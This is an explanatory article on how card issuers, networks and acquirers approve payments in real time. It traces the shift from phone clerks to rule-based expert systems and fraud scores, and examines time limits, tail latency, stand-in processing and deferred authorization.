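# Real-time card payment authorization: fraud decisions under limits of time and volume

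## What happens between the tap of a card and the approval?

Payment card authorization is the step in which the bank that issued a card approves or refuses a purchase before any money moves. It happens when someone taps a card in a shop, types a card number into a website or lets a subscription renew. The bank answers in seconds, according to Visa (2026), and ordinarily nobody there looks at the purchase first. Bank staff usually examine purchases only afterwards, when software has marked one as suspicious or a customer has complained. This could be because banks have so little time for each answer and so many answers to give.

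An ordinary card purchase involves five parties: the cardholder, the merchant, the issuer, the acquirer and the card network. The issuer is the bank that gave the cardholder the card, and the acquirer is the bank or processing company that handles card payments for the merchant. The network, such as Visa or Mastercard, carries messages between the issuer and the acquirer and sets the rules. The industry calls this arrangement the four-party model, which does not count the network. Visa (2025) states in its annual report that it issues no cards and extends no credit. Herbst-Murphy (2013) describes Mastercard the same way in *Clearing and Settlement of Interbank Card Transactions*, a record of a meeting between Mastercard officials and Federal Reserve analysts.

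### One purchase of $80

Suppose a customer taps her card on the terminal in a shoe shop to pay $80. Under EMV, the technical standard for chip cards, the terminal can refuse or approve the purchase on the spot, or request a decision from the issuer, as *The EMV Standard* (2020) explains. In this case it requests a decision from the issuer.

The request must contain the card number, the expiry date and the amount, according to Increase, a banking technology company, and it can carry much more. A chip card adds a short code, the cryptogram, as proof that it is the real card. The chip combines a secret key, which it shares with the issuer, with a counter that goes up by one at every transaction, and uses the result to compute the cryptogram from the details of the sale. The terminal does not have the key, so it cannot check the cryptogram and only passes it on, as *SoK* (2025), a survey of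 attacks on card payments, points out. The issuer can use its key to repeat the calculation and compare the two results. A thief who copies a cryptogram and sends it again should fail, because the counter has changed.

The request goes first to the acquirer, which checks that it is complete and in the standard format, then sends it to the network. The network passes it to the issuer, usually with a fraud score, a number that ranks the purchase by how likely it is to be fraudulent. If the issuer is unavailable or too slow, the network may answer in its place, which is called stand-in processing.

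The issuer does most of the checking. According to Herbst-Murphy, it checks whether the card is valid and whether the account is open, in good standing and has $80 of buying power left. Fraud controls apply at several points along the route. Many of the tests are plain if-then rules. Infinant's *Transaction Processing*, the documentation of a company that processes payments for issuers, gives an example of their order. The software first checks whether the purchase would break a daily or monthly spending limit, and declines it if so. It then checks whether the merchant is a gas station. A gas pump needs approval before anyone knows how much fuel the driver will take, so the account must hold a set minimum. If it holds less, the issuer may approve a smaller amount, provided the merchant accepts that. Other purchases pass at this point, subject to a separate assessment of fraud risk.

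The answer returns along the same path as a short response code. For the shoe shop, the code means "approved". A decline code carries more information, because the merchant has to decide whether to try again. Kalixa's *Visa System Integrity Fees*, a payment processor's guide for merchants, separates declines that can never be approved on a repeat attempt, such as those for a closed account, from declines that may succeed once someone has fixed the cause, such as a shortage of money in the account. Visa charges fees to discourage merchants from ignoring the difference. The issuer keeps a record of the declined request too, and Herbst-Murphy notes that it is used to detect fraud and answer the cardholder's questions.

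### Who supplies the score and who decides

Visa states that it scores every transaction on its network. According to Visa (2019), the network shares the score with the cardholder's bank, which decides whether to approve the purchase, decline it or flag it for a follow-up with the cardholder. Issuing banks also have their own fraud detection systems and keep the details private.

The bank decides through rules that its staff set in advance and software applies to each purchase as it comes in. Those rules need not run on the bank's own computers. Visa sells issuers a web tool in which, according to Visa's *Risk Essentials*, they can write, test and publish rules and flag transactions for review. In a case study of one Latin American issuer, Visa says the same tool can decline purchases during authorization and, within seconds, create fraud alerts, which are transactions marked for a person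 to examine.

The simplest rule is to set a threshold score above which the bank declines the purchase, asks for an extra check or sends it for review. Suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and the bank declines everything above 90. The shoes score 12 and pass. If the same customer had bought them at three in the morning in a country she had never visited, the score might have been 93, and the bank would have declined a genuine purchase, an error called a false decline. A threshold of 95 would have let her purchase through, but also any fraudulent purchase that scored 94. No threshold can prevent both errors as long as some genuine purchases score higher than some fraudulent ones.

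### When there is no terminal

The sale in the shoe shop is a card-present payment because the card is at a terminal. The terminal can have a cashier or be unattended, like a ticket machine. In a card-not-present payment, the card is not at a terminal. Mastercard's *Transaction Processing Rules* (2025) include online purchases, mail orders, phone orders and recurring payments in this class. Since April 2024, Visa's rules (2024) have also required acquirers to treat a card as absent when the device that reads it does not qualify as a proper acceptance device, such as when a card is tapped on the cardholder's own device.

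If the customer had bought the shoes online by typing in her card number, the issuer would not have received a cryptogram from the chip. Online merchants therefore ask for other evidence, often the three-digit code printed on the back of the card. The code suggests that the buyer has held the card or got the details from someone who has.

An online merchant or its processor may also screen the order before requesting authorization from the issuer. It can, for example, compare the delivery address with earlier orders or check how many cards the buyer has tried. Visa's 2019 announcement lists CyberSource Decision Manager, which does this kind of screening, among the company's risk tools. If an order fails the screening, the customer may well blame her bank, even though the bank never received an authorization request.

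The issuer can also step in before authorization through 3-D Secure, a protocol that connects the merchant's checkout page to the cardholder's bank. In the current version, as described in *Investigation of 3-D Secure's Model for Fraud Detection* (2020), the issuer assesses the risk of each purchase. If the risk is low, it relies on details of the buyer's browser, and the buyer notices nothing. If the risk is higher, it sends a one-time code to the cardholder's registered device, and the buyer must enter the code to continue. This kind of extra check is called step-up authentication. Visa's 2025 report mentions a newer form, still in a pilot, in which the issuer asks the customer to tap the physical card to confirm a risky purchase that it might otherwise have declined. In both forms, the payment waits for the customer to act, not for bank staff.

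### Approval comes first, the money later

When the terminal shows "approved", the shop has a promise of payment but has not yet received any money. In *SoK*, a survey comparing card networks with digital currencies, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026) stress that authorization moves no funds between banks. For an $80 purchase, the issuer temporarily holds that amount of the customer's balance or credit line so that she cannot spend it elsewhere, and takes on a conditional duty to pay.

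The next step is clearing, the exchange of records that establishes which bank owes what. Merchants typically send their approved sales to the acquirer in a batch at least once a day, and the acquirer sends them to the network. The network sorts the records by issuer and works out how much each bank owes or is owed. When the issuer receives the record of the shoe purchase, it matches it to the earlier authorization, drops the hold and posts the $80 to the customer's account. Card payments with a PIN in the United States were an exception when Herbst-Murphy wrote, because a single message handled both authorization and clearing, and only the money still had to be moved.

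Settlement is the movement of that money, which Li and colleagues say happens one or two business days after the transaction in many cases. The U.S. Treasury's *How CAS Works*, which explains how federal agencies accept cards, gives next-day availability of funds. Each bank pays or receives one net sum covering all its customers' purchases and refunds, rather than a separate $80 for the shoes. The shop receives somewhat less than $80 because the issuer deducts a fee before paying the acquirer, and the acquirer deducts its own charge before paying the shop.

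Even then, the payment can be reversed. Weeks or months later, the cardholder may object to a charge on her statement. Her objection is called a dispute, and the reversal that may follow is called a chargeback. The issuer submits the dispute to the network, which routes it to the acquirer, and the merchant may be able to contest it. If the cardholder wins, the network deducts the amount from the acquirer's next settlement and credits the issuer. Network rules set time limits for each side and determine which of them bears the loss.

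So the approval takes moments, but the money takes days and a complaint may take months, which leaves time for people to review the purchase. An analyst who opens the $80 purchase an hour after the tap can still call the cardholder and block the card before the next purchase. The analyst cannot simply withdraw the approval, however. Herbst-Murphy reports that under Mastercard's rules an issuer must honor a transaction that the merchant and acquirer submit on time. In any case, the customer has already taken the shoes. An online merchant can still hold back a parcel that it has not yet shipped.

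### What counts as fraud

In the simplest case of fraud, someone other than the cardholder uses the card, or only its number, without permission. A thief who taps a stolen card presents a genuine chip, which produces a correct cryptogram, so the issuer has to notice that the purchase does not fit the cardholder's habits. A thief who has only the number cannot produce the cryptogram and tends to shop where none is required.

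In an account takeover, a criminal gains control of the cardholder's account with the bank or a merchant, for example by obtaining a password. The criminal may then change the phone number or delivery address on file. This can defeat the extra checks, because the one-time code goes to the criminal's phone and the parcel goes to an address the merchant has on record.

A false claim, which the industry calls friendly fraud, comes from the genuine cardholder, who makes a purchase, receives the goods and then denies making the purchase or says the goods never came. There may be nothing to detect at authorization, because the cardholder is using her own card in the usual way and the deceit begins only with the dispute. Friendly fraud is also hard to tell from an honest mistake. When Visa announced new dispute services in 2026, it referred both to friendly fraud and to disputes that start in confusion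 over legitimate charges, as when a customer does not recognize a name on her statement.

In a scam, the real cardholder intentionally makes the payment, but a swindler has deceived her about what she is paying for. Scams therefore fit none of these descriptions well, and Visa's 2025 report treats them as a distinct form of fraud. Verifying the buyer's identity does little to prevent them, since the buyer is who she claims to be.

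### Latency and volume

Latency is the time one decision takes. If the terminal shows "approved" two seconds after the tap, the shop experiences a latency of two seconds. The issuer has less than that for its checks, because the message has to travel there and back. Volume is the number of decisions in a given period. A small bank that answers 600 requests between noon and one o'clock has a volume of 600 an hour.

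If a bank had people approve purchases, hiring more of them would let it process more requests but wouldn't make each decision faster. Ten clerks can handle about ten times as many requests as one, but each customer at a terminal would still have to wait while a clerk read her request and decided.

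## Who approved card purchases before machines did?

In the 1960s, bank clerks approved card purchases while customers waited at the counter. *Think of it as Money* (Stearns, 2007), a history of Visa that draws heavily on interviews with the people who built it, reconstructs a typical 1968 purchase with a BankAmericard, as the Visa card was then called. By then, Bank of America had licensed the card to 254 banks, and 6 million people carried one.

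### A phone call for large purchases

Suppose the customer in the shoe shop had bought her $80 shoes that year. The shop would first have compared the price with its floor limit, the amount below which a merchant could accept a card without asking anyone. The limit was typically $50 for an ordinary shop, or $100 if the card had a star on the front, and it was higher for airlines and hotels. If her card had a star, the customer would have signed the sales slip and left. Otherwise, the shop would have had to phone for authorization.

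The call went to the authorization center of the shop's bank, the acquirer. The first four digits of the card number told the operator which bank had issued the card. If it was the operator's own bank, the operator searched a printed list of "hot" cards, which were stolen or on hold for another reason. The operator then checked a massive binder of account sheets with each customer's balance, credit limit and payment history, and a handwritten list of the approvals clerks had given since the last printing. If everything was in order, the operator gave the shop a code to write on the slip.

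If a different bank had issued the card, the operator put the shop on hold and phoned or telexed that bank, where a second clerk went through the same kind of paper. Estimates from the time put the average authorization at five to twenty minutes. Two banks in Seattle and Tacoma, which had a lot of business between them, called each other in the morning and kept the line open so their clerks could talk over a speakerphone.

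Banks would have liked to check every purchase because the issuer bore fraud losses if the merchant had followed the rules. But according to Stearns, the clerks and phone calls would have cost more than a small purchase earned, and the delay might have sent customers back to cash and checks. The floor limit was a compromise that reduced calls by letting merchants approve small purchases themselves. There seem to be no published counts of how many purchases exceeded the limit or how many clerks the banks employed.

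Thieves soon worked out the limits and made many small purchases instead of a few large ones. Someone who stole a new card from a mailbox could use it for a week or more before the first sales slip reached the issuer by mail. For purchases below the limit, the main defense was a list of stolen cards for merchants to check. In the 1970s the card associations mailed out a list every week, which The Green Sheet, a payments trade magazine, describes as the size of a telephone book. Some merchants also committed fraud by systematically inventing sales small enough to need no call, according to Cryptosmith's *Pragmatic Security*, a history of the Visa card.

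Honest merchants often skipped the checks too. A study by Stallwitz, which Stearns cites, found that nearly all merchants complained about the speed of authorization. Some admitted encouraging customers to pay by cash or check when a purchase was over the limit. Suburban shops in particular avoided both the list and the call, because either might offend a customer. Other merchants judged customers by their appearance, or wrote down a code from an earlier sale. An issuer could reclaim the money if it proved that the merchant had not called, but this required a manual audit, and most card centers were already struggling with their paperwork.

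Nobody knows exactly how much this cost, because banks did not have to publish their losses. Federal Reserve studies put total losses on bank cards, including unpaid debts, at $12 million in 1967 and $115.5 million in 1970. The Nilson Report, an industry newsletter, estimated losses from fraud alone at $140,000 in 1967 and $2.2 million in 1969. Many of the people Stearns interviewed disputed the newsletter's accuracy in general.

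### The computer takes over the decision, then the call

By 1970 the industry regarded authorization as its most urgent operating problem. The wait for approval was putting off customers and merchants, and the floor limits meant to shorten it were letting fraud through. Changing the limits could not solve both problems, since lowering them reduced unchecked purchases but required more calls.

National Data Corporation in Atlanta, which began processing card payments in 1968, seems to have been the first company to offer automated decisions. Merchants still phoned a center, but the person who answered only typed the details into a terminal. A central computer then applied rules that each bank had chosen. Most banks had it look up the card number in a file of accounts to refuse. Some also had it track how much each customer had left to spend and what the customer had bought in the past seven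 days. Authorization took 22 seconds on average for cards from the company's client banks.

Shorter calls also meant that a center needed fewer operators. In 1971 Omniswitch, a New York authorization service for Master Charge (now Mastercard), handled up to 2,500 merchant calls an hour. That many calls would have kept more than 200 operators on the phone at once if each call took five minutes, but only about 15 if each took 22 seconds.

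Credit Systems Incorporated, a processor for banks in Missouri and neighboring states, also replaced the operator in early 1971. Merchants entered the details on a touch-tone phone, and a recorded voice announced approvals but never refusals. If the computer could not approve a purchase under its rules, it transferred the call to a person, who looked at the account on a screen and decided. The trade press did not explain this choice. Stearns suggests that the company may have wanted a person to confirm a refusal because a mistaken one embarrasses a good customer, or that a refusal from a recording may have seemed inappropriate at the time.

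Omniswitch's computer could also return a "referral" instead of an approval or a denial. The operator then connected the merchant to the issuer's staff for further details. So by 1971, when many banks still had no automated authorization, people were already moving from approving routine purchases to judging doubtful ones.

Terminals on the shop counter made the process even faster. They read the card and sent its details over a phone line, so nobody had to read out or type the number. Omniswitch's terminals, on trial from June 1971, cut the average time to 15 seconds. Merchants found this almost too fast, and the company added a delay. National Data Corporation's terminals took seven seconds. However, the early machines cost $500 to $1,000 each, so they suited only large merchants.

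A bank in Columbus, Ohio, used such terminals to abolish the floor limit in a trial that began in October 1971. It installed 58 of them at 29 merchants and had the computer authorize every purchase. The cost of a clerk's time was no longer a reason to leave small purchases unchecked. Customers were less impressed than the merchants. The 20,000 residents who received cards made only about 20,000 transactions in the first 100 days.

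Purchases far from home remained slow to approve because the merchant's bank and the issuer often had no electronic link, so their clerks still had to talk to each other. National BankAmericard Incorporated, the association of banks that became Visa, considered building a shared network with Master Charge's association and American Express. Its head, Dee Hock, rejected the plan because he opposed a single, centralized system, though Stearns thinks he may have opposed any system he did not control.

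Hock got approval to spend $3 million on a separate system instead, according to American Banker's *2 networks 2 philosophies*. The system, later known as BASE I, was running by April 1973. It carried authorization requests between banks electronically, so clerks no longer had to relay the details by voice.

A shop without a terminal still had to phone its own bank. Merchants stopped making these calls as they adopted dial-up terminals, cheaper devices that read the card and contacted the authorization computer over an ordinary phone line. The terminals eventually replaced the printed lists of stolen cards as well. By 1984, the Visa system was almost entirely electronic.

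The main reasons for these changes were customers' waiting times and fraud losses, though industry leaders also hoped to cut operating costs. Volume mattered mostly because they wanted to grow. Stearns argues that the card systems could have continued, with difficulty, using manual authorization but could not have grown significantly.

### How American Express automated the doubtful cases

American Express issued its own cards and dealt directly with merchants, so it did not need to ask a second bank to approve a purchase. By the late 1980s, computers handled most of its transactions from start to finish. According to Kingston (1989) in *Commercial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a purchase typically went to a human authorizer if the cardholder had not yet paid any earlier charges, or if the size or frequency of the purchases suggested fraud. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* gives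 the example of a usually prudent spender buying a $5,000 Oriental rug.

For these cases the company developed the Authorizer's Assistant, an expert system (a program that applies human specialists' knowledge as if-then rules). It read the cardholder's past transactions and other account information. According to Harvard D3's *Fighting Fraud with Machine Learning at American Express*, the data came from up to 13 databases. The software could also supply polite questions for the authorizer to ask the cardholder by phone.

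An invented example shows how such rules can build on one another. Suppose one rule classifies a charge as out of pattern if it is ten times larger than any in the past year, as the $5,000 rug is. A second rule classifies a customer who has always paid on time as a good credit risk. Under a third, if a good credit risk makes an out-of-pattern charge, the authorizer should check that the buyer is the real cardholder. The authorizer asks the buyer a few questions and types in the answers, and a fourth rule recommends approval if they match the account.

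The actual system ended with an assessment of the cardholder's creditworthiness and a recommendation to approve or decline. Another screen summarized the conclusions behind the assessment and justified each with a brief description of company policy, so an authorizer who disagreed could see which conclusion to question.

Accounts differ on who made the final decision. *Time* wrote that the computer would decide whether to allow the purchase, while Kingston describes a system that made recommendations. Both descriptions fit *The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992), a later account by American Express staff and a software supplier. The company's main authorization system referred difficult charges to the Assistant, which settled some automatically and sent the rest, with advice, to a human authorizer.

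The best evidence of the Assistant's accuracy comes from tests before full deployment. Kingston reports that it authorized 96.5 percent of transactions correctly, against an average of 85 percent for human authorizers, and was usually much faster. He does not say how many transactions the test included or how the testers decided which answers were correct, and his sources include an employee of Inference, the company that supplied the development software. The figures are not an independent measurement of performance in daily use.

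According to the same article, the software could not draw conclusions from the name of the shop or restaurant, as a person might, or make allowances for a customer who explained that it was winter and his wife had just had a baby prematurely. An authorizer could take such an explanation into account, at the risk of believing a lie.

According to Tech Monitor, the system went into service at Christmas 1988 with 1,000 rules and covered only the company's green card. American Express says use throughout the United States began in November 1989. A few years later, *AI at AmEx*, a column in Dr. Dobb's, claimed that the system did the work of 700 authorizers and put estimated savings in the tens of millions of dollars. The column does not explain either figure. The savings could include wages, fraud losses or unpaid debts, so they are weak evidence of how well the system detected fraud.

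The company's own reasons were more about volume and cost than customers waiting at the till. Dzierzanowski and colleagues call "referral reduction" a goal in a high-volume business and say such systems let the company grow while controlling expenses. They also mention shorter training, more consistent service and lower losses from fraud and bad credit. They do not say what share of purchases needed a referral.

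Their paper is mainly about a second expert system, the Credit Assistant, which helped analysts review accounts for unpaid debts and possible fraud. A review could last weeks, so nobody had to decide within seconds. Even so, managers could use a control panel to give the software more authority to resolve cases without human intervention if volumes were unexpectedly high.

### From rules to fraud scores

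Rules have to come from someone who already knows what to look for. In the early 1990s HNC, a California software company, offered card issuers a product called Falcon, which used a neural network instead. This is a statistical model that learns from past examples of fraudulent and genuine purchases to give the fraudulent ones higher scores. A score alone did not provide the kind of explanation that the Authorizer's Assistant displayed.

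Fraud losses are the obvious motive for buying such a product, but this step is less well documented. Stearns ends his account in 1984, and the American Express papers from around 1990 deal with rules, so it is hard to say how much staff costs or the growing number of purchases also contributed.

*American Express Authorizer's Assistant* (Hernandez, 2001) quotes Marilyn Stark, the director in charge of the Authorizer's Assistant, who said that the industry had moved on to neural networks and other new technologies but that her system "never went away". It still handled the small percentage of requests that needed human attention. Its core had grown to more than 3,000 rules, and the whole system to about 35,000.

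Referrals to a person at the issuer, by contrast, became less common. Omniswitch's third answer had survived as an instruction to the merchant to call the issuer, which worked only if someone at the till could call while the customer waited. Online checkouts and ticket machines have no cashier, so the growth of such sales probably made the response less useful. Step-up authentication can now check with the cardholder directly, without a clerk at the merchant or the issuer. It is unclear when most issuers abandoned the call, or whether they did so mainly to spare customers the wait or to save money on answering the phone.

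## How long does the decision have, and what happens when it is late?

Under the April 2024 edition of Visa's rules, an issuer has ten seconds in most of the world, and five in Europe, to answer an authorization request for a purchase in a shop. Visa last updated these limits in October 2018. If an issuer misses the limit, Visa answers in its place.

A ten-second limit is long for a computer, but most of the people who used to approve purchases could not have met it. Even National Data Corporation's computer-assisted calls, which averaged 22 seconds, would usually have taken too long, and so would an American Express authorizer who stopped to question a cardholder by phone.

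The ten seconds apply only to the issuer. The acquirer and the shop's terminal have their own timers, which run longer because the request has to travel to the issuer and back. The authorization window is the time between sending the request and when an answer is too late to use, so its length depends on whether it is measured at the shop or at the issuer. The fraud model usually gets only a small fraction of a second, because the issuer has other checks to make while the customer waits.

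### The issuer's deadline

Visa gives issuers outside Europe 25 seconds to answer an ATM withdrawal request and 10 seconds to answer a purchase request. In Europe, issuers have five seconds for both. The same banks answer both kinds of request, so the time limits probably reflect custom and customers' patience as well as computer speed.

In the United States, an issuer's response time must also average no more than five seconds in each calendar month, including responses the network gives on its behalf. Issuers everywhere must provide authorization 24 hours a day, seven days a week.

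Mastercard's public rules of June 2025 contain no limit in seconds and refer issuers to timer values in a separate manual. Visa's public rules include the response limits, though they omit some proprietary and security details.

Mastercard publishes the penalties it may charge issuers that fail too often. The general rule covers ATM withdrawals and purchases with Maestro, its debit brand. An issuer's performance is substandard if, for two months in a row, more than 2 percent of these transactions fail because the issuer is unavailable, malfunctions or takes too long. In Europe the rule covers all transactions, and the limit is 1 percent in two months of any six. The penalty is $15,000 for a first or second occurrence and $20,000 for later ones. These sums are small for a large bank, which probably worries more about customers who switch to another card after an embarrassing refusal.

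### How long the shop waits

Suppose the issuer in the shoe shop example takes nine seconds to answer. It has met its deadline, but the customer has waited longer than nine seconds because the request and the answer also take time to travel. If the terminal had timed out after nine seconds, the approval would have arrived too late.

Visa therefore requires acquirers and merchants outside Europe to wait at least 15 seconds before giving up on a shop purchase. If the issuer uses its full ten seconds, at least five remain for the rest of the authorization process.

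*System, Method, and Computer Program Product for Dynamic Authorization Response Timeout* (2023), a U.S. patent application, gives typical acquirer timeouts of at least 25 seconds for shop terminals and at least 35 seconds for ATMs. Acquirers deal with issuers in several regions and tend to set timeouts long enough for the slowest. The application also mentions terminals that wait 120 or 150 seconds, depending on how they connect. It presents these figures as examples and notes that there may be no standard.

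When the terminal times out, the customer may pay in cash and leave with her shoes. If the issuer's approval arrives after that, $80 of her money is on hold for a card payment that never happened. She cannot spend that money until the issuer receives a reversal, a message that cancels the authorization. Visa requires the merchant to send one. Mastercard requires acquirers to support reversals for when they cannot deliver the answer to the terminal.

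### What the published scoring times measure

Companies that sell fraud scores advertise times of about one to 60 milliseconds, or thousandths of a second. Visa's *Intelligent transaction security*, a marketing page for issuers, says its software evaluates more than 500 attributes of each transaction in about a millisecond. FICO's *Infographic* says Falcon, which HNC developed and FICO now owns, performs 15,000 calculations in 40 to 60 milliseconds. Mastercard's Decision Intelligence Pro takes less than 50 milliseconds, according to FF News' *Mastercard supercharges consumer protection with gen AI*, which reads like a company announcement. These are the companies' own claims, and there seem to be no independent measurements.

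The companies' figures appear to measure different things, so the 40-fold difference between Visa's and FICO's doesn't mean that Visa's software is 40 times faster. Visa's figure appears to cover only evaluating the attributes, perhaps with all the data already in memory. FICO's covers detecting fraud from data that include the account's history, so it may include the time to fetch that history. Mastercard's is the time the new software takes to improve a score that the network already supplies to banks, and it is unclear whether this includes producing the original score.

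The companies also don't say whether their figures are averages or how long the slowest cases take. "Less than 50 milliseconds" could be a maximum that the software rarely approaches, while "about a millisecond" could be an average, with some decisions taking much longer. The figures probably also come from different hardware and different dates.

*KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) reports more complete measurements for software that detects money laundering in instant bank transfers, which European banks must complete within ten seconds. The test used simulated payments on an ordinary four-core processor, so the results are weak evidence of how fast a card network's computers are. The model took a median of 0.42 milliseconds, meaning that half the payments took less time. The whole decision, including fetching the data, took a median of 2.71 milliseconds and 7.97 at the 99th percentile, meaning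 that only 1 in 100 took longer. A vendor could accurately advertise this system as taking less than half a millisecond or about eight, depending on which steps it timed and whether it reported the median or the 99th percentile.

### Where the time goes

The patent application adds up the time a card payment takes at each step. It counts the travel time on each leg and the handling time at the acquirer and the network twice, once for the request and once for the response. It counts the issuer's processing time only once. The application cites a benchmark of two seconds for a typical chip card transaction and an older one of eight to thirteen seconds.

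The table below divides two seconds among the steps of the $80 shoe purchase. The individual times are invented, and real ones vary with the shop's connection and the bank's systems.

| Step | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Travel and handling between terminal, acquirer and network, both ways | 1,700 |
| Travel between network and issuer, both ways | 100 |
| Looking up the customer's history | 40 |
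| Computing the fraud score | 50 |
| Applying the issuer's rules | 10 |
| Checking the card, the account and the balance | 100 |
| Total | 2,000 |

The customer waits two seconds, but the network waits only 300 milliseconds for the issuer, which is 3 percent of the ten seconds that Visa allows. The fraud score takes 50 milliseconds, so a model twice as fast would shorten the customer's wait by 25 milliseconds, too little for anyone to notice.

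If the model in this example took ten times as long, or half a second, to score a purchase, the issuer's total time, including travel, would rise to 750 milliseconds and still meet the deadline. The rulebook therefore does not require issuers to score a purchase within 50 milliseconds, though they have other reasons to keep the model fast.

A slower fraud model can cost more to run because more scores are in progress at once. If a bank receives 1,000 requests a second and each score takes 50 milliseconds, it has about 50 scores in progress at any moment. If each takes half a second, it has about 500 in progress and may need ten times as much computing capacity. A slow model is therefore more expensive for a bank with many customers than for one with few, even if both have the same deadline.

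Designers can also shorten the customer's wait by handling some work separately from the payment. Abolfadl's system records its decisions and sends alerts this way, so a slow disk cannot delay the answer. The standard method of explaining a score took a median of 576 milliseconds, nearly three times Abolfadl's 200-millisecond limit for the entire decision. A second model, trained to imitate that method, took 2.4 milliseconds. But the test could not establish how well it imitated the original, because most of the payments had only one possible explanation to choose from.

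### Why the slowest 1 in 100 matter

The other reason to keep the model fast is that some purchases take much longer than usual to process. A database may be busy, a connection may be congested, or thousands of people may be paying at once on the Saturday before Christmas. A faster model leaves more time for these delays.

An average can hide these cases. Suppose one bank answers every request in 320 milliseconds, while a second answers 99 out of 100 requests in 200 milliseconds and the remaining one in 12 seconds. The second bank's average is also about 320 milliseconds, and both banks easily meet Visa's five-second average for the United States. But the second bank misses the ten-second deadline once in every 100 purchases. A customer who uses her card 300 times a year can expect about three late responses, which she is more likely to remember than the purchases that went through quickly.

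Tail latency, the time taken by the slowest few cases, gets worse when one decision depends on several pieces of data. Suppose the issuer looks up ten items at once, and each lookup has a 1 in 100 chance of being slow. If the delays are independent, the chance that all ten are fast is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90 percent, so nearly 1 purchase in 10 has to wait for at least one slow lookup.

Adding up the slowest times for each step, however, can overstate the total, because the steps may not all be slow on the same payment. In Abolfadl's test, the 99th-percentile times of the separate steps add up to about 12.4 milliseconds, but the 99th percentile for the whole decision was 7.97 milliseconds. The payment with the slowest data lookup was not the one with the slowest explanation. The 99th percentile for the whole decision also ranged from 3.6 to 8.0 milliseconds between runs on the same machine, depending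 on what else the machine was doing. An issuer therefore has to time whole decisions while its systems are busy.

An issuing bank can limit the damage from a slow fraud model by giving the model its own deadline. If no score has arrived after, say, 200 milliseconds, the bank can decide using only its rules and the account balance. It loses some accuracy on that purchase but still makes the decision itself.

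In the patent application's example, most of an issuer's answers arrived within a few seconds, but 64,486 of them (0.336 percent) took longer than ten seconds. These figures imply a total of about 19 million transactions. The application does not include the issuer's name or any information about how typical it is. At that rate, the issuer would be well within the 1 percent limit in Mastercard's European rule, provided it had few failures of other kinds.

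### When the network answers instead

Stand-in processing is as old as Visa's network, according to Nilson Report's *Visa Adds Artificial Intelligence to Stand-In Processing* (2020). It covers planned maintenance, breakdowns and slow replies. Suppose the issuer receives the request for the $80 shoes but hasn't replied after ten seconds.

The network then follows instructions the issuer gave it in advance. These are mostly limits, such as how many purchases or how much spending the network may approve on one card in a day. The issuer sets limits because the network usually does not know the customer's balance. If the daily limit is $500 and the network has already approved $450 on her card that day, it declines the shoes, even if she has thousands of dollars in her account.

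Mastercard requires stand-in limits at or above its default values, so an issuer cannot tell the network to refuse almost everything. An issuer that sets higher limits accepts more risk.

The network also checks the card. Mastercard's rules require stand-in processing to verify the chip's cryptogram, so a copied card should still fail. Visa requires issuers to list lost, stolen and counterfeit cards in its Visa Account Screen file, along with accounts that must always be approved or always declined. The network can presumably check this file when the issuer doesn't respond.

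If the purchase passes, the merchant receives an ordinary approval. Visa creates the authorization code itself, and the acquirer must give it to the merchant. The cashier and the customer have no reason to suspect that the bank never answered, but codes in the electronic message record who made the decision. *Stand-in Details*, documentation from the payment processor Fiserv, lists separate Mastercard codes for the stand-in system and for a backup route to the issuer, and a Visa code for a stand-in answer after a timeout.

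Afterwards the network sends the issuer a record of the decision, called an advice, so that the issuer can hold the $80 and update its own fraud checks. If the issuer's computers are down, the network sends the record once they are running again. The issuer may then discover that it would have refused the purchase because the account was empty or the customer's recent spending looked suspicious. It still has to pay, because Mastercard makes the issuer liable for every transaction that the stand-in service approves.

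There are exceptions. If Mastercard detects fraud in a range of card numbers, it may choose to decline some or all stand-in requests for those cards. In the European Economic Area and the United Kingdom, banks can choose another company to carry their Mastercard authorization messages. That company must provide a backup service, which need not be Mastercard's.

According to the patent application, stand-in processing also has an approval rate about 20 percent below that of issuers, because its rules are simple and some issuers have provided only a few of them. If the same drop applied to the 64,486 late answers in the application's example, stand-in processing would have refused roughly 13,000 purchases that the issuer would have approved. This estimate is rough because it is unclear from the application whether the 20 percent is a relative drop or a difference in percentage points. Some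 of those purchases may have been fraudulent.

In 2020, Visa added machine learning to stand-in processing to try to improve these decisions. Issuers that use the service, called Visa Smarter Stand-In Processing, must obtain any permissions they need and set limits for it. These limits override the issuer's other stand-in settings if they conflict. Mastercard advertises a similar feature, Dynamic Decisioning, which considers more than 200 variables. There seems to be no independent evidence of how often either network's software makes the decision the issuer would have made.

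When an issuer's computer fails to answer, the decision passes to another computer, not to a person. Bank staff may learn of the purchase only after the customer has left.

### Waiting another two seconds

In the patent application's example, most late answers arrived within 11 seconds, just after the network had answered for the issuer. If the network had waited two seconds longer, the issuer could have decided many of these purchases itself.

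The application proposes to extend the deadline case by case. The network first waits the usual ten seconds. If no answer has come, it checks whether the issuer is eligible for more time. If so, a machine-learning model predicts how much longer to wait, using the issuer's past response times and details such as the type of terminal, the country, the season and the time of day. If the answer arrives within the extra time, the network passes it to the shop. Otherwise stand-in processing takes over as before.

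The model runs only after the ten seconds have expired, so it does not slow the vast majority of purchases. The total wait must also be shorter than the terminal's timer. For a terminal that waits 120 seconds, the application sets aside ten seconds for travel and handling, which leaves up to 110 for the issuer. It recommends a much more cautious extension of two seconds for the example issuer.

This is a proposal, and the application reports no trial in which the model reduced the number of refusals. Some of its figures may also be out of date. It lists a limit of 15 seconds for issuers in Canada, Latin America and several other regions to answer a request from a shop, but Visa's 2024 rules allow ten. An extra two seconds would help a slow computer, but a fraud analyst would barely have time to open the record.

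### Payments that go ahead first

Some purchases must go through in less than two seconds. At a busy subway station, long lines would form if every passenger had to wait at the gate for a bank to answer. Transit operators therefore often open the gate after a brief check of the card and request authorization later, which is called deferred authorization. Merchants also use it when they have no connection, for example on some flights.

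The issuer can still decline a deferred request, but by then the passenger has taken the ride. Visa's rules let the operator send the request again and collect the fare if the issuer approves it. When the operator knows the fare at the time of the tap, it may resend the request at most twice within 14 days of the first refusal. If these attempts fail, the operator may lose the fare, unless another rule or agreement makes the issuer pay.

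In an offline approval, the chip and the terminal approve the purchase within limits set in advance, without contacting the issuer. The issuer learns about the purchase when the acquirer submits the record for payment. Issuers can choose whether their cards allow offline approval. Under Mastercard's rules, if a purchase that qualifies for offline approval cannot be approved offline, the terminal must try to reach the issuer, and if that also fails, it must decline the purchase.

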